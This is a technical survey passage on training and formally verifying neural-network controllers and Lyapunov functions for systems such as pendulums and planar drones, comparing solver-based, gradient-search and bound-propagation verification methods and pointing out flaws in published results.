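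For the pendulum, only sin θ needs such bounds. Between θ = 0 and θ = 1, the straight line through the ends of the curve lies below it, and the parallel line that touches the curve from above is 0.060 higher. After one time step, this gap leaves an uncertainty of about 0.059 radians per second in the angular speed. Halving the interval shrinks the gap to 0.008 on one half and 0.021 on the other.

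This enclosure can cause false alarms, because the solver may return a state that violates the condition only with a successor the true dynamics never produce. Wu and colleagues therefore check each returned state against the original equations. If it is not a real counterexample, they split the small box that contains it and run the solver again. The number of boxes grows quickly with the number of state variables. They divide only the range of the angle for the pendulum, but for the planar drone they divide the ranges of the tilt and all three speeds, which gives 512 boxes before any further splitting.

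### What the check proves, and for which states

Like the 2019 method, this one leaves out a neighbourhood of the target, here a small box in which every coordinate has absolute value below ε = 0.1. Outside the box, V must be positive and must fall by more than a fixed amount ζ at every step. A trajectory from x₀ must therefore enter the box within about V(x₀)/ζ steps, or V would become negative. It may leave again, but a single step can carry it only a short way, and then V falls again. Under further conditions on ε, Wu and colleagues prove that the state keeps returning to the box and stays near it.

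Their proof also requires the controller's output at the target to be close to the equilibrium input, an assumption the 2019 formula omits. They write that this input is zero in three of their four test systems, where a controller without constant terms meets the requirement automatically. But by their printed equations, it is zero in only two, because following a circle takes a steering input of 0.1 and the planar drone needs 19.6 newtons from each rotor to hover.

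The last step is to choose the threshold ρ. Dai and colleagues use the minimum of V on the boundary of the checked box, which is not enough in discrete time because a state can jump over the boundary. Wu and colleagues first calculate how far outside the box a single step can take the state. They then use the solver to find the minimum of V over the shell between the boundary and that distance, and set ρ just below this minimum. A trajectory that starts in the sublevel set cannot jump out of the box, because it would land in the shell, where V is above ρ, whereas each step from inside the sublevel set lowers V from a value of at most ρ.

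The shell can be thick. The pendulum's box extends to 12 in both coordinates, and by the paper's formula, its angular speed can change by up to 10.6 in one step, so the shell reaches about 22.6. With the published formula for ρ, a trajectory cannot leave the region, although Yang and colleagues later listed this method among those where it might.

### Gradient search inside the loop

A solver call is expensive. When Wu and colleagues ran the 2019 method on a pole balanced on a cart, one run completed 167 dReal checks in two hours, or one every 43 seconds. Their own training therefore uses projected gradient search in every update and calls the mixed-integer solver only occasionally:

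1. Start from an LQR controller or one trained by reinforcement learning, and train V for it using gradient search alone.
2. Run the gradient search from newly drawn states, and keep the resulting states that violate a condition or barely meet it.
3. Update the controller and V on these states, a random sample of earlier ones, and every counterexample that the solver has ever returned.
4. After a fixed number of updates, call the solver. If it finds counterexamples, add them to the permanent set and go back to step 2. If it proves that there are none, stop.

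The random sample keeps the training set from growing without limit and prevents a few difficult states from distorting V elsewhere. To save time, the solver can recheck only the boxes that failed before, as long as it checks every box again at the end. A violation that gradient search misses can therefore require another round of training, but it cannot end up in the certified region.

### Results on four systems

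The table gives averages for controllers that started from LQR. Region size is an area for systems with two state variables and a volume for systems with more. The last column gives the largest average region size among the older methods.

| System | State variables | Checked box | Running time | Size of region | Share of box | Best older method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | ±12 | 8.1 s | 61 | 11% | 14 |
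| Path following | 2 | ±3 | 9.8 s | 8 | 22% | 1.8 |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | ±1 | 0.9 h | 0.021 | 0.13% | none |
| Planar drone (as published) | 6 | ±1 | 13 h | 0.011 | 0.02% | none |

With the same torque limit on the pendulum, the 2019 method averaged 519 seconds and succeeded in only 20 per cent of its runs. On path following, it took 109 to 151 seconds. Starting from reinforcement learning instead of LQR raised the average size of the region for path following from 8 to 9, but the preparation took about 155 seconds. The reported running time of 14 seconds appears to leave this out.

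The areas for the pendulum need careful interpretation. Its torque limit is about eight times the largest torque from gravity, so the task is easy. The box also spans 24 radians, almost four full turns, so it includes the same physical position of the pole several times. The older methods used smaller boxes, which limited the regions they could find.

Two further experiments separate the effect of gradient search from that of the solver. In one, Wu and colleagues removed gradient search, so the mixed-integer solver had to find all the counterexamples. Training on the pendulum then took more than 300 seconds instead of 8.1, the average region shrank from 61 to 42, and the success rate fell from 100 to 80 per cent. On path following, the time rose to more than 550 seconds, and only 10 per cent of the runs succeeded. Gradient search made training at least 37 times faster on the pendulum and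 at least 56 times faster on path following. The paper describes the slowdown on path following as "several orders of magnitude", which these numbers do not support.

The other experiment kept gradient search but replaced the mixed-integer solver with dReal. This made little difference on the pendulum, where training took 6.0 seconds and the region had an area of 57. On path following, dReal raised the training time from 9.8 to 421 seconds, and 40 per cent of the runs failed. On the two larger systems, no run finished within the time limit. The choice of solver therefore matters mainly for the harder systems, while gradient search helps even on the easiest one.

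### The missing states in the planar drone's check

The planar drone is called PVTOL, for "planar vertical takeoff and landing". Wu and colleagues reported that every run produced a provably stable controller for it, but the program had not checked the whole region.

The paper defines the states to check by 0.1 ≤ ‖x‖∞ ≤ 1, where ‖x‖∞ is the size of the largest coordinate. This excludes only a small box around the target, which makes up one millionth of the volume. However, the code applied the lower limit to the coordinate smallest in size, so it skipped every state with at least one coordinate below 0.1 in size. For example, it did not check a fast, strongly tilted drone whose horizontal position was within 0.1 of the target.

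We can calculate from this published description how much of the space went unchecked. In a box with sides from −1 to 1, each coordinate has an absolute value of at least 0.1 over 90 per cent of its range. All six are that large in 0.9⁶ of the volume, about 53 per cent, so about 47 per cent went unchecked. The unchecked share must have been higher close to the target, where the reported region lies. The average region has the same volume as a cube with sides of 0.47, and in such a cube around the target, all six coordinates are that large in only about 4 per cent of the states.

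These percentages understate the damage to the proof, because the check proves convergence for almost no starting state. The unchecked states form six slabs that cross at the target and divide the rest of the box into 64 separate corner pieces. V provably falls at states in these pieces, but a trajectory from there to the small box around the target has to pass through a slab, where V may rise, unless all six coordinates drop below 0.1 in the same step.

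Yang and colleagues report the error in a comparison of this verifier's running time with that of a faster one. They found it in the code released by 10 December 2023 and could reproduce the paper's results with the wrong region. A version released on 29 December corrected the condition, but training on PVTOL then no longer succeeded. Yang and colleagues do not say whether the solver kept finding counterexamples or ran out of time, so the original controllers may have been unstable or merely unproven. They conclude that the method scales to the pole on a cart, which has four state variables. The conference's abstract of *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* still lists PVTOL as a success, although the first valid proofs for it came later, from training on guaranteed bounds.

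### Structured Lyapunov functions (2026)

More recent work keeps the mixed-integer check but changes the form of V. In November 2026, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, compared several network types that make V positive by construction. The most successful, called PLNet, sets

V(x) = ½‖G(x) − G(0)‖²,

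where the network G can neither shrink nor stretch distances beyond fixed factors μ and ν. V therefore always lies between ½μ²‖x‖² and ½ν²‖x‖². This keeps the sublevel sets from becoming very long and thin, which helps when the region has to fit into a box. The square makes the program quadratic instead of linear, which generally lengthens the check.

Ledesma Martin and Pauli used the pendulum and path-following systems from 2023, with the same boxes and solver software, and ran each type of V five times. On the pendulum, PLNet gave an average region of 132, compared with 60 for a plain quadratic V and 40 for an unstructured network. PLNet and the quadratic V passed the solver's first check in every run, while the unstructured network needed more than five rounds on average. On path following, PLNet's region was only slightly larger than the quadratic V's, at 13.6 compared with 12.1.

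They then enlarged the regions without retraining. The solver checked successive rings around the original box until one failed, and they computed a new threshold ρ for the largest box that passed. This raised PLNet's average region on the pendulum to 821, against 324 for the quadratic V. On path following, the quadratic V did better, reaching 56 against PLNet's 24. A neural V can therefore do worse than a quadratic one outside the states it was trained on.

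The check still omits a small neighbourhood of the target. Ledesma Martin and Pauli also assume that the controller holds the system at its target, but the controller is an ordinary network, and they describe no construction that ensures this. Their two test systems have only two state variables each, and they leave larger systems to future work.

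## Yang et al. (2024): gradient search alone during training

Yang and colleagues used only gradient search during training, whereas Chang and colleagues and Wu and colleagues also called a solver. They left the proof to a verifier that ran on the finished networks. They also relaxed the condition the networks had to meet. On a drone with six state variables, training worked only with the relaxed condition.

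### Outside the region, or decreasing

The decrease condition has to hold only inside the sublevel set. But the shape of that set changes with the weights of V, and many verifiers accept only a fixed set such as a box. Earlier methods therefore worked in two steps. They proved a decrease throughout the box, apart from a small neighbourhood of the target, and then looked for a sublevel set that fits inside the box. Yang and colleagues merge the two steps into one condition, which every state x in the box B must meet:

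( F(x) ≤ 0 and x⁺ lies in B )  or  V(x) ≥ ρ.

F(x) is again the violation of the decrease condition. A state with V(x) ≥ ρ lies outside the region S, so it passes the check regardless of how the closed loop behaves there.

This makes S invariant, meaning that no trajectory leaves it. Any x in S has V(x) < ρ, which rules out the second alternative, so V decreases and the next state lies in the box. By the earlier convergence proof, the trajectory then stays in S and converges to the target.

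The converse also holds. If V decreases and the next state stays in the box for every x in S, then every state in the box meets the condition, because each one is either in S or has V(x) ≥ ρ. Requiring the condition over the whole box is therefore no stricter than the proof requires.

The older condition, which requires V to decrease over the whole box, can be impossible to meet even when a smaller region can be verified. Take x⁺ = x(0.5 + x²) on the box from −1 to 1, with V = x² and κ = 0.1. States near 0 move towards it, but the system also rests at x = ±0.707, and states further out move away from 0. No V can decrease at these other resting points, so a proof over the whole box is impossible. The combined condition holds with ρ = 0.44. States with |x| of at least 0.663 satisfy it because they lie outside the region, and at all other states each step multiplies V by at most 0.94², or about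 0.88.

Here the designer could shrink the box to ±0.66 and lose nothing. With more variables, a box that lies entirely inside a curved region of attraction may cover little of it. In their tutorial on the verifier, Li and colleagues call the whole-box approach "typically overly conservative" and warn that it is likely to fail even when a valid V exists.

### A disc or the whole square

Yang and colleagues illustrate another cost of the two-step method with a two-dimensional integrator, a point that the controller pushes around a plane:

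x⁺ = x + 0.1u,  u = −x.

Each step multiplies both coordinates by 0.9. Let B be the square from −1 to 1 in each coordinate, V the squared distance from the target at its centre, and κ = 0.1. Then V(x⁺) = 0.81V(x), which is less than (1 − κ)V(x) = 0.9V(x) everywhere except at the target, and the next state is always in B. Every trajectory that starts in B therefore converges to the target.

The two-step method cannot certify the whole square, because it accepts only sublevel sets that fit inside the square. The largest is the disc of radius 1, which covers 79 per cent of the square. V equals 2 at the corners, and the combined condition allows any ρ above that, which makes S the entire square.

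The gap grows with the number of variables. The largest ball that fits inside a six-dimensional cube fills about 8 per cent of it, and in eight dimensions about 1.6 per cent. A trained V can have level sets that fit a box better than a ball does, so these numbers illustrate the geometry but do not predict the gain on a real system.

When the box cuts off part of the sublevel set, a decrease in V no longer keeps trajectories inside the region, because a state near a side of the box can cross it while V falls, even in tiny steps. Requiring x⁺ to lie in B prevents this. Li and colleagues explain that in continuous time, the corresponding requirement is for the motion not to point outwards where the region meets a side of the box.

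### Functions that are valid before training

Part of the proof holds for any weights. With the target at 0, the controller is

u = clip( N(x) − N(0) + u\* ),

where N is a network, u\* is the equilibrium input and "clip" cuts the result off at the limits of the motor. This construction avoids the error in the 2019 code.

V takes one of two forms:

V(x) = |φ(x) − φ(0)| + ‖(εI + RᵀR)x‖₁  or  V(x) = xᵀ(εI + RᵀR)x.

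Here φ is a second network, R is a matrix adjusted during training, I is the identity matrix, ε is a small positive number, and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's coordinates. Both forms are zero at the target. The quadratic form equals ε‖x‖² + ‖Rx‖², which is positive at every other state. The vector (εI + RᵀR)x is therefore also nonzero at those states, so the first form is positive there too.

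The networks are small. For the pendulum, φ has hidden layers of 16, 16 and 8 neurons, and the controller has four layers of 8. For the drone, the controller has two layers of 8, and V is quadratic. Yang and colleagues note that a quadratic V is often easier to train and interpret, although a network can represent more shapes.

### Turning the condition into a loss

Gradient methods need a number to reduce, and the condition contains an "and" and an "or". Let H(x⁺) be the total amount by which the next state overshoots the limits of the box, or zero if it stays inside. The loss at a state x is

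ℓ(x) = max( 0, min( max(0, F(x)) + c₀H(x⁺), ρ − V(x) ) ),

with c₀ a positive constant. The sum represents the "and": neither term can be negative, so the sum is zero only if V decreases and the next state is in the box. The minimum represents the "or", because the smaller of two numbers is at most zero exactly when at least one of them is. The loss is therefore zero at every state in B exactly when the condition holds throughout B.

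Training starts with an empty data set D and repeats the following steps:

1. Draw many points on the boundary of the box. Move them by projected gradient descent to lower V, and project them back onto the boundary after each step. Set ρ to γ times the lowest value found, with γ > 1.
2. Draw many states in the whole box and move them by projected gradient ascent to raise ℓ.
3. Add the resulting states to D.
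4. Adjust all the weights by gradient descent on the total loss over D, for several passes.

The search in step 1 may miss the lowest point on the boundary, which makes ρ too high. In the two-step method, this would invalidate the result, because the sublevel set would extend beyond the box with no check on what happens at the edge. In this loop, γ is set above 1 so that the set does extend beyond the box, and the term H penalises any state in the region whose successor leaves the box. The threshold in the final claim comes from the verifier, so an error in ρ during training cannot make that claim false.

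As printed, step 3 keeps every state that the search returns, including those that meet the condition. States that meet the condition add nothing to the loss at first, but if a later update breaks the condition at one of them, that state adds to the loss without another search.

The box also grows during training. In *Lyapunov Stable NN Controllers*, the code released with the paper, Yang, Dai and colleagues recommend starting with a box a tenth of the full size in each direction. Training on a larger box then starts from the networks trained on the smaller one. The early stages are easier because a smooth system is almost linear close to its target.

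### Keeping the region large

If ℓ were the only loss, training could succeed by making the region tiny. The total loss therefore has further terms:

L = Σ ℓ(x) + c₁L_region + c₂‖w‖₁ + c₃L_observer,

where the sum runs over D, w contains all the weights, and c₁, c₂ and c₃ are positive constants.

L_region stands in for the volume of the region, which has no simple formula. The designer picks *candidate states* that the region should contain, and each adds

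max( 0, V(x)/ρ − 1 ),

which is zero once V(x) is at most ρ. Dividing by ρ closes a loophole. Multiplying V by a small constant would bring it below any fixed threshold, but ρ comes from V on the boundary and shrinks by the same factor.

The term also counteracts a side effect of ℓ. Suppose a state violates the decrease condition by 0.5, but V there is only 0.01 below ρ. The minimum in ℓ is then 0.01, and its gradient depends only on V(x). Gradient descent raises V at this state until the state is outside the region. This state contributes no gradient to the controller, because V(x) does not depend on the controller. Without the term, violations near the edge would keep shrinking the region.

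Irregularly scattered candidates can pull the region in conflicting directions and make the decrease condition harder to meet. Yang and colleagues want all candidates to have the same value of V, so they begin with states on a level set of a reference function, the quadratic V of the linear-quadratic regulator (LQR). Once training has produced a reasonable region, they choose new candidates slightly outside it.

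Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, consider this dependence on a classical solution a burden on users of the method. Their own loss penalises high values of V at random states from the box, but only while too few of those states lie in the region. Li and colleagues similarly criticise counterexample-guided training in general because, in their experience, it typically needs a specially designed starting point.

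The term ‖w‖₁ penalises large weights. Yang and colleagues include it to limit how sharply the networks' outputs can change as the state changes, which makes the later proof easier. It should also help the gradient search, because the narrow bump that gradient ascent missed in the one-dimensional example had very steep sides, and a network needs large weights, or many weights acting together, to produce them.

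### Controllers that see only part of the state

The controllers in the previous sections receive the exact state. A real machine often measures only part of it, such as a joint's angle but not its speed. Control from such measurements is called *output feedback*. Yang and colleagues add a third network, an *observer*, to estimate the missing quantities.

Let y be the measurement, h(x) the measurement that a state x would produce, x̂ the current estimate and f the equations of motion. The next estimate is

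x̂⁺ = f(x̂, u) + O(x̂, y − h(x̂)) − O(x̂, 0),

where O is the observer network. The first term predicts the next state from the estimate. The other two correct this prediction if the measurement differs from the expected one. When the estimate is exact, y equals h(x̂), the two terms cancel, and the next estimate is exact too. The controller receives both x̂ and y, so it can react differently to two states that have the same estimate but produce different measurements.

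Stability now means that the state reaches its target and the estimation error e = x̂ − x goes to zero. Yang and colleagues combine x and e into one state with twice as many variables, then apply the same condition and training loop to it. The term L_observer penalises the distance between the next estimate and the true next state at randomly drawn states. They found that without this term, training can easily diverge and leave the observer unstable.

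They tested two such systems. In one, a pendulum's controller measures only the angle, and the motor can supply at most a third of the largest torque that gravity exerts. In the other, a drone moving in a vertical plane has to fly at a constant height of one metre. Its lidar measures the distance to the ground along six rays, up to five metres. The horizontal position does not matter, so the state variables are height, tilt, their rates of change and the four estimation errors.

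Sum-of-squares methods cannot handle this sensor directly because the distances involve a division by a cosine and a cut-off at five metres, neither of which is a polynomial. According to Yang and colleagues, nobody had formally proved stability for a system with a neural controller and observer before these two. The model has no sensor noise or wind, and the only uncertainty is in the starting state and the first estimate.

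### How large the regions are

Yang and colleagues also applied the combined condition to the networks that the method of Wu and colleagues had produced for the pendulum and path following. They did not retrain the networks, so the comparison isolates the effect of the condition. It certified larger regions than before. The new regions ran along the boundary of the box, while the old ones touched it at a single point.

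Training with the combined condition enlarged the regions further. In both systems, the new region contains every region from earlier methods that Yang and colleagues compared it with. Shi and colleagues later measured the regions by counting grid points and found an area of 239 for the pendulum, compared with 53 for the networks from the 2023 method. The gain on path following was much smaller, from 14.4 to 18.3.

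The table lists the sizes Shi and colleagues measured and the training times they recorded when they ran the released code. The box volumes and shares follow from the published limits.

| System | State variables | Volume of box | Certified region | Share of box | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, strong motor | 2 | 576 | 239 | 41% | 8.4 min |
| Pendulum, weaker motor | 2 | 576 | 187 | 33% | not given |
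| Path following, wide steering limit | 2 | 36 | 18.3 | 51% | 12.4 min |
| Path following, narrow steering limit | 2 | 36 | 10.5 | 29% | not given |
| Pendulum, angle only | 4 | 23 | 6.3 | 27% | 7.3 min |
| Planar drone | 6 | 2,714 | 3.3 | 0.12% | 8.1 min |
| Planar drone with lidar | 8 | 0.0010 | 0.0000000067 | 0.0007% | 7.5 min |

The weaker motor can supply 1.02 times the largest torque from gravity, which is barely enough to hold the pole at any angle. The stronger motor has the torque limit used in the 2023 experiments.

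Two of the boxes are uncertain. For the pendulum where only the angle is measured, Yang and colleagues list a box with a volume of 2.5 at the lowest torque limit, which is too small to contain a region with a volume of 6.3. The table uses the larger box that Shi and colleagues list. Yang and colleagues used that larger box in another experiment, with a motor about four times as strong, so the region of 6.3 may belong to that easier problem. For the planar drone without lidar, Shi and colleagues list a tilt range twice as wide as the one in the original paper. With their box, the share would be 0.06 per cent.

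The certified regions for the drones fill a tiny share of their boxes, partly because an ellipsoid fills little of a box in six or eight dimensions. But in simulations, Yang and colleagues found that the controller with lidar brought the drone to the right height from most states in the box, although the certified region covers only seven millionths of it. The controller therefore seems to work from many more states than the proof covers. Simulations cannot prove this, because they test only some of the possible starting states.

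### What the combined condition changed on the drone

For both drones, Yang and colleagues also tried training with the older condition, which requires V to decrease throughout the box. The gradient search kept finding violations, and training never eliminated them. When they trained the lidar controller with the combined condition, the search soon stopped finding violations.

This comparison uses gradient search both times and changes only the condition, so it gives little evidence about how gradient search compares with an exact solver. The older condition can be satisfied only if the whole box lies inside the region of attraction. If the box is too large for that, no set of weights satisfies the condition, and an exact solver used during training would also have kept returning counterexamples. Gradient search was good enough to expose this problem, but fixing it required a different condition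 or a smaller box.

### Where the search has no gradient

In step 2 of the printed algorithm, the search maximises the clipped function ℓ, which is also the training loss. This is a weakness because ℓ is flat wherever V(x) > ρ, and also inside the region wherever the condition holds with some margin. Trial states there do not move, as in the earlier example of the bump.

Only trial states that start at a counterexample can move. The gradient steps therefore make known violations worse, which is useful for training, but only the random draw can find new ones.

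The one-dimensional system x⁺ = x(0.5 + x²) illustrates this problem. If the threshold is too high, at ρ = 0.6, the region extends to |x| = 0.775, but the decrease condition fails from |x| = 0.670 outwards. Violations inside the region occupy about 10 per cent of the box, and a search with the printed ℓ finds them only if it starts in that 10 per cent.

Shi and colleagues write the violation without the outer max(0, ·), so states outside the region have a gradient towards lower values of V, and hence into the region. In the example, this raises the share of all starts from which the search reaches a violation to 33 per cent. Removing the clipping around F(x) as well lets the search move from states that meet the condition towards those that come closest to breaking it, which raises the share to 51 per cent with small steps.

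The problem is worse for the drones. At the end of training, the certified region contains about one in 800 uniformly drawn states for the planar drone and about one in 150,000 for the lidar drone. With the printed ℓ, starts outside the region stay outside, where no violation can occur. Of a million starts for the lidar drone, about seven would fall in the region, which is very few for a search in eight dimensions.

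Yang and colleagues do not discuss this problem in the paper or in the instructions for their code. A program can easily avoid it by searching with a function that still has a slope where ℓ is flat, or by drawing more starting points from inside the region. The instructions describe a test at the end of training that runs gradient search once more and usually finds no counterexample. The strength of this test depends on which function the search maximises and where it starts. With ℓ as printed in the paper and uniformly drawn starting points, the test would establish almost nothing for the lidar drone.

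If the test finds a counterexample, the instructions recommend switching off training on violations and lowering γ until the search finds none. Lowering γ shrinks the region instead of improving the controller. This is reasonable if all the violations lie near the region's edge, but excluding one close to the target would shrink the region to almost nothing.

### Whether cheap counterexamples are enough

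Yang and colleagues conclude that "these cheap counterexamples are sufficient for guiding the training procedure" and that the computationally intensive verification has to run only once, after training. They claim only that gradient search can guide training, and they still rely on a verifier for the proof. Elsewhere they say the counterexamples are sufficient when combined with "strategic regularization", meaning loss terms such as the penalty on large weights. They also point to similar findings for image classifiers.

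Their main evidence is that a verifier later proved the regions of all the systems they trained, with up to eight state variables. These proofs show that gradient search left no violations inside the regions, even though verification took as long as 8.9 hours. Shi and colleagues blame the long verification time on the training method, which doesn't take into account how hard the networks will be to verify.

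The training times support the claim too. All five runs that Shi and colleagues timed took between 7 and 13 minutes, and the drone with eight variables took no longer than the pendulum with two. The solver-based methods took seconds for the pendulum and many hours for the drones. These times come from different systems and computers, so only the trend is informative.

Showing that a solver adds nothing would require a direct comparison. One could train the same networks under the combined condition, once with gradient search alone and once with occasional solver calls, and count how many runs end in a proof. Yang and colleagues report no such experiment and no success rates. In the closest test, Wu and colleagues removed gradient search from their loop and showed that gradient search helps, but they did not report what happens without the solver.

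Li, Zhong and colleagues reran the 2024 method as a baseline in their 2025 paper on Zubov sampling. The method succeeded in every run on the planar drone and in 80 per cent of the runs on path following, but failed in every run on balancing a pole on a cart. The cart and pole system has four state variables, fewer than the drone, so the number of variables alone does not explain the failures. The cause could be missed counterexamples, a poor starting point or an unsuitable choice of candidate states.

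In November 2026, Yarbrough and colleagues returned to using an exact verifier inside the training loop. Their program, Hyperlyve, uses the verifier to find counterexamples across the whole domain, then a local optimiser to move each one to the worst violation nearby. Gradient steps suit this second task well, and even the clipped ℓ has a slope at a counterexample. The exact search replaces the random starts of the 2024 method, so it cannot miss a violation with a tiny basin.

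The training loop in Yang et al. ends with a candidate region, whereas Hyperlyve's ends with a certified one. The verifier still has to determine whether the candidate region is valid and how large ρ can be.

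## Proving the learned region after training

Testing individual states cannot prove a candidate region at any useful scale. A finite set of tests proves something about the states in between only if we know how fast the violation F can change. Suppose F changes by at most 10 per unit of distance (10 is a *Lipschitz constant* of F) and every tested state has F ≤ −0.01. Each test then proves F ≤ 0 within a distance of 0.01/10 = 0.001 of the tested state.

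Now take a box with six state variables and sides of length 2, and lay a grid with spacing h over it. The centre of a grid cell is h√6/2 away from the nearest grid points, so h can be at most 0.002/√6. This puts about 2,450 points along each side and

(1000√6)⁶ ≈ 2 × 10²⁰

points in the box. At a billion tests per second, checking them would take almost 7,000 years. The same calculation gives two million points for two variables and 4 × 10²⁷ for eight.

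Even this assumes a margin of 0.01, which cannot hold near the target because F approaches zero there, and a Lipschitz constant, which itself needs a proof. Shi and colleagues point out that some earlier work assumed such a constant without computing it in practice.

α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Yang and colleagues used, bounds F over a whole box of states at once and divides the box only where the bound is too loose. For a planar drone with six variables, Shi and colleagues report that it needed 154 million boxes. That is a large number, but it is about a trillion times smaller than the grid.

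### Straight-line bounds

The verifier treats the dynamics, the controller and V as one calculation made of elementary steps. Multiplying by weights and adding are linear, so they cause no error. For every other step, the verifier needs a linear lower bound and a linear upper bound on the result that hold over the range of inputs the step can receive. Li and colleagues list these bounds in their 2026 tutorial.

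If the input y of a ReLU lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the bounds are

αy ≤ ReLU(y) ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l),

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. The upper bound is the straight line through the two ends of the graph. If y cannot change sign, the ReLU is linear over the whole range and the bounds are exact.

The sine needs more care because its curvature changes sign. Between 0 and π the curve bends downwards, so the line through the ends of the range is a lower bound and a tangent is an upper bound. Between −π and 0 the curve bends upwards, so the tangent is the lower bound and the line through the ends is the upper bound. If the range includes both positive and negative angles, both bounds are tangents.

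Products appear in a quadratic V and in the equations of a drone, where the thrust multiplies the sine of the tilt. If x ≥ lₓ and y ≥ l_y, then (x − lₓ)(y − l_y) cannot be negative, and multiplying out gives

xy ≥ l_y x + lₓ y − lₓ l_y.

The other bounds follow in the same way. One of them, on the square where x and y range from 0 to 1, is xy ≤ x, which overestimates xy by up to 1. On the square from 0 to 0.5, it becomes xy ≤ 0.5x and overestimates xy by at most 0.25, so halving the sides cuts the maximum gap to a quarter.

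### Working backwards to the state

The verifier starts at the end of the calculation, where F is a linear expression in the outputs of the last neurons. To get an upper bound on F, it replaces each output that has a positive coefficient by its upper line, and each output that has a negative coefficient by its lower line. The result is linear in the inputs of these neurons, which are in turn linear in the outputs of the layer before. The verifier repeats the replacement layer by layer until only the state variables remain:

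F(x) ≤ a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ + b  for every x in the box.

The right-hand side is largest when each variable with a positive coefficient is at its upper limit and every other variable is at its lower limit. If this maximum is zero or less, the verifier has proved F ≤ 0 on the box.

This method, called *bound propagation*, accounts for the same state entering every part of the calculation. For the expression x − 0.9x with x between 0 and 1, bounding each term separately with intervals gives an upper bound of 1, because the first x can be 1 while the second is 0. Working backwards combines the terms into 0.1x, which gives an upper bound of 0.1.

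Bounding a neuron requires the range of its input, which the verifier can find by applying the same procedure to the part of the calculation before that neuron. According to Li and colleagues, one backward pass takes about as long as computing a gradient. The pass is also differentiable, so the bound can serve as a training loss. For continuous-time systems, the verifier adds the derivative of V to the calculation and bounds it in the same way.

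### A network small enough to verify by hand

Let the state be a single number with x⁺ = x + u, and let the controller have three neurons:

u = −0.8 ReLU(x) + 1.2 ReLU(x − 1) − 1.5 ReLU(x − 2).

Take V = |x|, κ = 0.1 and the box from 0.5 to 3.5. In this box x is positive and x⁺ lies between 0.1 and 1.6, so we can drop the absolute values:

F(x) = x⁺ − 0.9x = −0.7x + 1.2 ReLU(x − 1) − 1.5 ReLU(x − 2).

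The largest value of F is −0.2, at x = 2, so the decrease condition holds. The verifier has to prove that the condition holds without being given this maximum.

The input of the second neuron, x − 1, ranges from −0.5 to 2.5. Its coefficient is positive, so we use the upper line, (5/6)(x − 0.5), and the term contributes at most x − 0.5. The input of the third neuron ranges from −1.5 to 1.5. Its coefficient is negative, so we use the lower line, α(x − 2). Together,

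F(x) ≤ 0.3x − 0.5 − 1.5α(x − 2).

The right-hand side reaches 0.55 at x = 3.5 with α = 0, and 1.9 at x = 0.5 with α = 1. The best choice is α = 0.2, which cancels the x term and leaves 0.1. This is far below the 2.65 that separate intervals would give, but it is still positive, so the box remains undecided.

Now split the box at its midpoint, x = 2:

- From 0.5 to 2, the third neuron is always zero. The input of the second ranges from −0.5 to 1, so its upper line is now (2/3)(x − 0.5). This gives F(x) ≤ 0.1x − 0.4, which is at most −0.2.
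- From 2 to 3.5, both neurons are always active. F(x) is exactly −x + 1.8, which is at most −0.2.

The proof succeeds on both halves. The split helped by fixing neurons on one side of their kink and tightening the linear bound for the neuron that could still switch sides.

The α in the verifier's name refers to the slopes of these lower lines, which the verifier can tune to improve the bound. The β refers to splitting the range of a neuron's input instead of the box of states. Shi and colleagues note that the verifier usually splits neurons, but that Yang and colleagues set it to split the box of states because their systems have few state variables.

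A bound that fails to prove a whole box can still prove part of it. With α = 0, the example gave F(x) ≤ 0.3x − 0.5, which is negative for every x below 5/3, so only the states from 5/3 to 3.5 still need to be proved. The second neuron is always active there, and α = 1/3 gives a bound of −0.2 without any split. *Clip and Verify*, from the α,β-CROWN Team at UIUC, speeds up the verifier by trimming boxes in this way.

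### Splitting boxes and handling "or"

With more variables, the verifier keeps a list of undecided boxes. It takes a batch from the list, bounds F on each box, discards the boxes it has proved and splits each of the others in two. If the list becomes empty, the proof is complete. This method is called *branch and bound*. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of boxes at a time.

The simplest rule for choosing which side to split is to halve the longest one. Li and colleagues often prefer to halve the side with the largest product of its length and the size of its coefficient in the linear bound. Suppose the angle has a range of 2 and a coefficient of 0.1, while the speed has a range of 0.5 and a coefficient of 4. The products are 0.2 and 2, so the verifier halves the speed range, even though it is shorter.

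The verifier splits the combined condition of Yang and colleagues into separate statements that must all hold. The first is "F(x) ≤ 0 or V(x) ≥ ρ". The others replace F(x) ≤ 0 with a single limit on one coordinate of x⁺, such as the first coordinate being below its upper limit. With six variables, there are 13 statements, one for F and one for each of the 12 limits. The verifier bounds both alternatives in each statement over a box, and the box passes if every statement has at least one alternative that holds throughout the box.

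A box can fail this test even though every state in it satisfies the condition. This happens with the earlier system x⁺ = x(0.5 + x²), with V = x² and κ = 0.1. V decreases fast enough for |x| up to 0.6698, and with ρ = 0.44, states with |x| of at least 0.6633 lie outside the region. The interval from 0.6 to 0.8 fails because V doesn't decrease fast enough on all of it and not all of it lies outside the region, so the verifier has to split the interval somewhere between 0.6633 and 0.6698.

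The number of cuts needed depends on ρ. If the verifier starts from the interval between 0 and 1, keeps halving and has exact bounds, its seventh cut is the first to fall in the gap. With ρ = 0.4 the gap is wider and five cuts are enough, while ρ = 0.448 takes 11. The extra cuts take little compute in one dimension, but in six or eight dimensions the verifier has to cover the whole edge of the region with small boxes, so a threshold close to the largest valid one can take much longer to prove.

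### Proved, refuted or undecided

The verifier repeats its initial gradient search in the smaller boxes during branch and bound. This helps it find narrow violations, like the bump in the earlier example, because the bump occupies a larger share of a small box.

If every box passes, the region with this ρ is certified, provided that the program has no bugs and rounding errors do no harm.

If the search finds a state x that breaks the condition, the region is refuted, and so is every other region with a threshold above V(x), because they all contain x. Regions with lower thresholds could still be valid.

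If time runs out first, the region is neither proved nor refuted. Some boxes may have passed, but a trajectory may run through an undecided one. We can sometimes still prove a smaller region. Let ρ′ be the smallest guaranteed lower bound on V over the undecided boxes. If we lower the threshold to ρ′, these boxes all lie outside the region and pass. The other boxes passed with a higher threshold, so they still pass. This proves the region with threshold ρ′, although it is tiny if an undecided box is close to the target.

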